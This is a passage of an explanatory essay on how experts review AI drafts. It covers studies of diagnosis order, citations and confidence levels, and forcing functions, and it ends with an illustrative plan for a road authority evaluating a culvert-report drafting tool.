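A list helps less when only one item can be right. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, tested a diagnostic system called PULSE on 82 difficult hormone-related cases. Its first diagnosis was right in 57% of cases, and one of its four candidates was right in 79%. Five junior specialists first diagnosed the cases alone and were right about 35% of the time. After seeing the system's output, they improved substantially, to between 48% and 56%, but the right diagnosis was often on the list and they didn't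 pick it. None of the five did better than someone who always took the system's first candidate.

The third option is for the expert to do the work and the model to criticise it. This saves no writing time but may prevent mistakes. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) explores a related idea, evaluative AI, in which the system gives evidence for and against possible answers instead of recommending one.

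In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had a customised GPT-4 diagnose the case itself, then produce a table showing which diagnoses came from the doctor, the model or both, with a short critique of each. In the group where doctors answered before consulting the model, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the consultation and fell in 12.

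But a critic that has read the expert's answer tends to move towards that answer. Everett and colleagues compared a sample of 58 cases. When the model had seen the doctor's three diagnoses, all three appeared in its own list 48% of the time, even though the researchers had told it to disregard them. When the model went first, this happened 3% of the time. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) names the same weakness in its title, and includes a procedure in which the model can analyse the case before the clinician shares any reasoning.

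The road authority could avoid the problem by using two sessions. In the first, the model analyses the site from the files alone. In the second, it compares that analysis with the engineer's finished report and lists the differences. This seems sensible for the built-up sites, where she writes the report herself but might still overlook something.

### Who goes first

An expert may anchor on the AI's assessment if she sees it before deciding, but she may ignore good advice if she decides first. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 animal X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis, then saw the AI's assessment and could revise their diagnosis.

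The AI put a red flag on a finding when the AI's confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start identified 71% of the flagged findings, against 65% for those who decided before seeing them. The flag itself had a strong effect. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start identified 20% of findings just below the 60% mark and 48% of those just above it, although the AI's confidence was almost the same.

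Deciding first did weaken this effect, but the radiologists then hardly used the AI, changing only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers. The results below are for the findings that radiologists usually agree about.

| | Saw the AI at once | Decided first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Taken at face value, these figures show that deciding first raised accuracy by four points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by two when the AI was right. At those rates, it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong about 6% of the time. The differences are small enough to be chance, so the one-third figure is only an illustration. The calculation also counts all mistakes as equally bad. If the AI errors that experts miss are much worse than the errors experts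 introduce, deciding first could be worthwhile even with an AI that is wrong much less than a third of the time.

Trials with doctors don't favour deciding first either. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the overall scores for the two orders were close, but doctors who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. They also took less time per case (631 seconds against 688), though that difference could be due to chance. They may have done better partly because the model's advice was less independent when it answered second.

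Huang, Ling and colleagues also tried both orders. Three other junior specialists saw PULSE's output alongside the case from the start and were right 45% to 60% of the time, much like the five who decided first. The doctors who decided first ended up agreeing with the system more, the opposite of what anchoring would predict. The groups were small and separate, so this may just reflect who was in them.

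Whether the expert or the model goes first probably matters less than people expect, at least for average accuracy, and a full report takes too long to write twice. The engineer could write down only the few choices that would ruin the report if wrong, such as what covers the land and which method suits it, and then open the draft. This takes a few minutes and makes her look at the photograph before she sees a plausible number and is tempted to skip it.

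### What comes with the draft

A model's draft can come with sources, a confidence level for each statement, a list of assumptions, and tests. *The Checking Problem*, a July 2026 study of document work in regulated finance, has the most detailed figures on sources and confidence levels. It tested four models on six tasks, such as extracting the terms of a fund, reconciling an account and comparing several funds' fees. Each model worked in three setups. In the plain setup, it just did the task. In the second, it also had to cite a passage and state its confidence for each item, and decline to answer when the document gave no answer. In the third, it did all that and then checked its own output against the source.

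The question was how much of the output a person must review to keep the remaining errors below 1% of items. The reviewer starts with the items the model is least confident about and stops at a cutoff.

| | Plain | Citations and confidence | With self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items that were right | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Share to review, with a cutoff set in advance | 100% | 49% | 44% |
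| Share to review, with a cutoff set in hindsight | 37.5% | 40% | 47% |
| Combinations of model and task that stayed within the error limit | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Running time | 9.7 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 22.1 seconds |

Citations and confidence halved the review work by showing the reviewer where to look first, but they didn't make the output more accurate. Self-checking reduced the review work a little further, but took 2.3 times as long to run as the plain setup. It exceeded the allowed error rate in four combinations, and the setup with citations did so in three of its 20. *The Checking Problem* calls self-checking the only setup that exceeded the limit, which may be true of the average.

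The two rows on review differ because a reviewer can't know in advance where the errors are. Suppose a draft contains 100 figures, ranked by the model's confidence from lowest to highest, and one undetected error is acceptable. The three wrong figures rank 4th, 15th and 60th. Someone who knows this can stop after the 15th. The engineer has to use a cutoff that worked on earlier drafts, perhaps the 40th. If the model gives no confidence levels, she must check all 100. *The Checking Problem* set its cutoffs on half the cases and applied them to the other half, which is closer to what she would have to do.

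The paper reports that setting the cutoff in hindsight understates the amount of review by a factor of about 2.7. That ratio applies to the plain setup, where review is 100% with a cutoff set in advance and 37.5% with one set in hindsight. With citations and confidence, the ratio is only 1.2. With self-checking, the cutoff set in advance led to less review than the one set in hindsight, presumably because it let people skip items they should have checked.

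Halving the review may not halve an engineer's checking time, because the half that remains contains the doubtful items, which may take longest to check. The study calculated these shares without observing any reviewers, and most of its documents were artificial and cleaner than real ones. The confidence levels were also a weak guide to which items were right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong item, the right one had the higher confidence only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On summaries of real filings, the figure was 52%.

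A model's stated confidence may be least informative when the model and the expert disagree, which is when the expert most needs it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), 23 expert quiz players competed in teams with AI agents. When a player and an agent disagreed, the agent's stated confidence was hardly better than chance at predicting whether the agent was right.

In the setup with citations, 93% of the cited passages appeared in the document but, as in legal research, a real passage may not support the claim it is cited for.

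Listing the assumptions at the top of the draft would address the engineer's problem more directly. An engineer is more likely to question "Land cover: farmland, from the 2009 survey" on page one than a runoff value of 0.3 on page four. The evidence for this is thin. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people online review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The group that answered questions about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference was statistically clear only against the what-if group, not against the group that had no questions. Participants also had to answer questions about the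 assumptions, which is more demanding than reading a list of them.

Tests can find some errors without anyone reading the draft. Fahn and Li, in a commentary on AI at work, argue that software teams can no longer review every line and should put more effort into specifications and tests beforehand. For a culvert report, a spreadsheet could recompute the flow, and a script could compare the land cover in the draft with the latest official map. Only the second test would have caught the retail park, because it uses information from outside the draft. Fahn and Li also warn that people check less carefully once they believe a system has already checked. The draft should therefore state what each test covered instead of carrying a general mark of approval.

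### Making people think before they accept

Some designs force people to stop and think. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people online looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestions immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them.

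When the AI was wrong, the participants picked the right ingredient to replace this often:

| No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | One of the three forcing designs |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the success rate, but participants still did far worse than people who had no AI. Buçinca and colleagues found no clear difference between the three designs, so the experiment doesn't show that giving an answer first works better than simply waiting.

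Over all the meals, including those where the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with the forcing designs and 56% of the time when they saw the suggestion immediately. So the forcing designs must have reduced accuracy somewhat when the AI was right. A team should probably use them only for decisions where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

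People also tended to like the AI less in the conditions where they were better at resisting its errors, so an authority that chose between designs by usefulness rating might pick the one that lets the most errors through. The participants were members of the public answering questions about food, so engineers may react differently.

A newer experiment, *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, September 2026), tested the effect of requiring written reasons. Students in a data science course each wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 gave them eight suggestions for improving it. Four suggestions were sound and four were deliberately flawed. For example, one flawed suggestion added an invented theory with false references. Of the 129 students in the main comparison, about half had to write a reason for accepting or rejecting each suggestion, while the rest only had to accept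 or reject it.

| | Chose only | Also wrote reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |

Unlike a general warning to be suspicious, writing reasons led the students to reject more of the bad suggestions without rejecting more of the good ones. On average, each student accepted about one fewer flawed suggestion. Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, writing reasons raised the typical time for all eight decisions from two minutes to five, or about 22 seconds more per suggestion.

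Many of the students' reasons were shallow, such as "it's reasonable" or "extra evidence always nice", and they still accepted two in five flawed suggestions. The study also involved students judging separate suggestions about their own proposals. An engineer knows more, but after her hundredth report she may type "looks fine" without thinking. It would be better to ask her for reasons on only two or three important choices, and to ask for evidence, such as the date of the photograph she used.

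### When to stop repairing

An engineer partway through a repair should continue only if finishing it would take less time than starting over. She doesn't know how long finishing will take, but she can estimate it from records of earlier repairs.

Suppose her team has timed 40 repairs of faulty drafts. After twenty minutes, 28 were finished. The other 12 needed another 55 minutes on average, while starting again with the survey data takes 45, so twenty minutes is a sensible limit on repairs. The team should check other limits the same way. If the drafts still unfinished after ten minutes needed only another 30 minutes on average, stopping at ten would be too early.

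To collect these records, engineers have to finish even the hopeless repairs for a while. If they abandon the worst drafts, the records will contain only the repairs that went well, and the limit will be too high.

If the method or framing is wrong, the engineer should start again immediately instead of waiting for the twenty minutes to pass.

No experiment seems to have tested such a rule for experts correcting drafts. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, describe a similar approach in a university economics course. A teaching assistant checked AI-written study guides, questions and podcasts against the lecturer's slides. When a section was vague or didn't fit the course, the team changed the instructions or generated the section again. Dang and Nguyen call the first drafts usable but not good enough to release. They didn't compare this approach with editing by hand or record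 how long it took, so the course shows that it is workable but not that it is faster.

### Time to check

None of these rules will help if the reviewer has no time to follow them. Tate and Yang, in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, describe workers who generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, sometimes on a subject they know little about, and send it to an expert who needs hours to correct it. They estimate that the author of an advanced draft used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that the shares have now reversed. This estimate is an impression following a panel discussion with people from industry, not a measurement. Some reviewers told them that they let things pass because they can't keep up.

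An organisation can schedule review like any other task. If a report needs 25 minutes of review and a team writes 40 a month, someone needs about 17 hours a month to review them. If nobody has those hours, the team should produce fewer drafts, even if the tool could write more, because unread drafts aren't worth much.

Fahn and Li go further and want firms to reward people for catching errors, because managers tend to notice finished documents and overlook careful checking. That seems right for promotions, but a bonus for every correction could be harmful because it would encourage engineers to change things that were right. A reviewer like engineer C, who repaired every wrong draft but spoiled nine good ones, would look like the best in the team. It is safer to pay for the time spent checking and to measure checking skill with drafts whose faults are already known.

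### A worked design for six engineers

Suppose a road authority has six engineers who write 50 short culvert reports a month, 40 about farmland and ten about recently developed land. It wants to know whether a drafting tool is worth keeping. The numbers below are illustrative, and another team would have to set limits based on the harm its own errors can do.

In a pilot, the model drafts 60 reports for sites that the authority has already dealt with, 40 on farmland and 20 on built-up land. Two engineers separately classify the errors in the drafts. The authority decides beforehand that the model will draft reports for a type of site only if at most 10% of the pilot drafts for that type contain a fundamental error.

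The engineers find fundamental errors in two of the 40 farmland drafts (5%) and nine of the 20 others (45%), so only farmland sites get drafts. Because the sample is small, the true rate for farmland could be as high as about 17%, which is a reason to test how well the engineers catch these errors.

Before opening a draft, the engineer looks at a recent aerial photograph and writes down the land cover and the method she would use. The draft begins with its assumptions, each with a source and a date. If the draft differs from her notes, she writes one sentence on which is right and what evidence she used. She discards the draft if its method is wrong or if she has spent twenty minutes correcting it. For built-up sites, she writes the report herself, and the model then compares her report with its own separate analysis.

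The authority runs a trial on the next 80 farmland reports, which take two months. Half of them, chosen at random, get a draft from the model, and the authority measures time and grades the results using the protocol described earlier. Eighty reports are too few to reveal a change in rare errors, so the engineers also correct 40 test drafts for sites in a neighbouring county. Half of these contain a planted fundamental error, and two other engineers have confirmed that the rest are sound. The engineers know that some drafts contain planted errors but not which ones, so they will probably be more alert and get better results than in daily work.

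**Decision.** The authority sets these limits before it sees any results, and the worst of the three results decides.

| Illustrative limits | Keep | Change something and test again | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's and reviewer's time saved per report | 8 minutes or more | Less than 8 minutes | No saving after a second test |
| Planted errors caught, out of 20 | 16 or more | 10 to 15 | Fewer than 10 |
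| Sound test drafts spoiled, out of 20 | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 | 4 or more |

The limit of 16 comes from the pilot. If 5% of drafts contain a fundamental error and the engineers catch 80% of those, about 1% of the finished reports will still have one. The authority considers that rate acceptable for farm tracks, but it would be too high for a culvert above a row of houses.

In the trial, drafts save the engineers 14 of the usual 75 minutes, with an interval from 3 to 25. The engineers make one sound draft worse and catch only 13 of the 20 planted errors. Five of the seven errors they miss involve outdated land cover, which some engineers had copied from an old file into their notes without opening the photograph. The authority therefore adds a script that compares every draft with the latest land-cover map, and repeats the test with 40 new drafts.

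This time, the engineers catch 17. A rise from 13 to 17 could easily be luck, but they no longer miss any of the land-cover errors, which is what the script was meant to achieve. The authority keeps the tool for farmland and plans to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

The testing also took about 114 hours: 60 to sort the pilot drafts, about 34 for the two rounds of test drafts, and 20 for blind grading. The drafts save 14 minutes per report, so at 40 reports a month they need about a year to save that much time. If the supplier replaces the model every few months and the authority tests each version this thoroughly, the testing will take more time than the drafts save. The authority could share the test drafts and results with neighbouring counties, or rerun only the planted errors for each new model.
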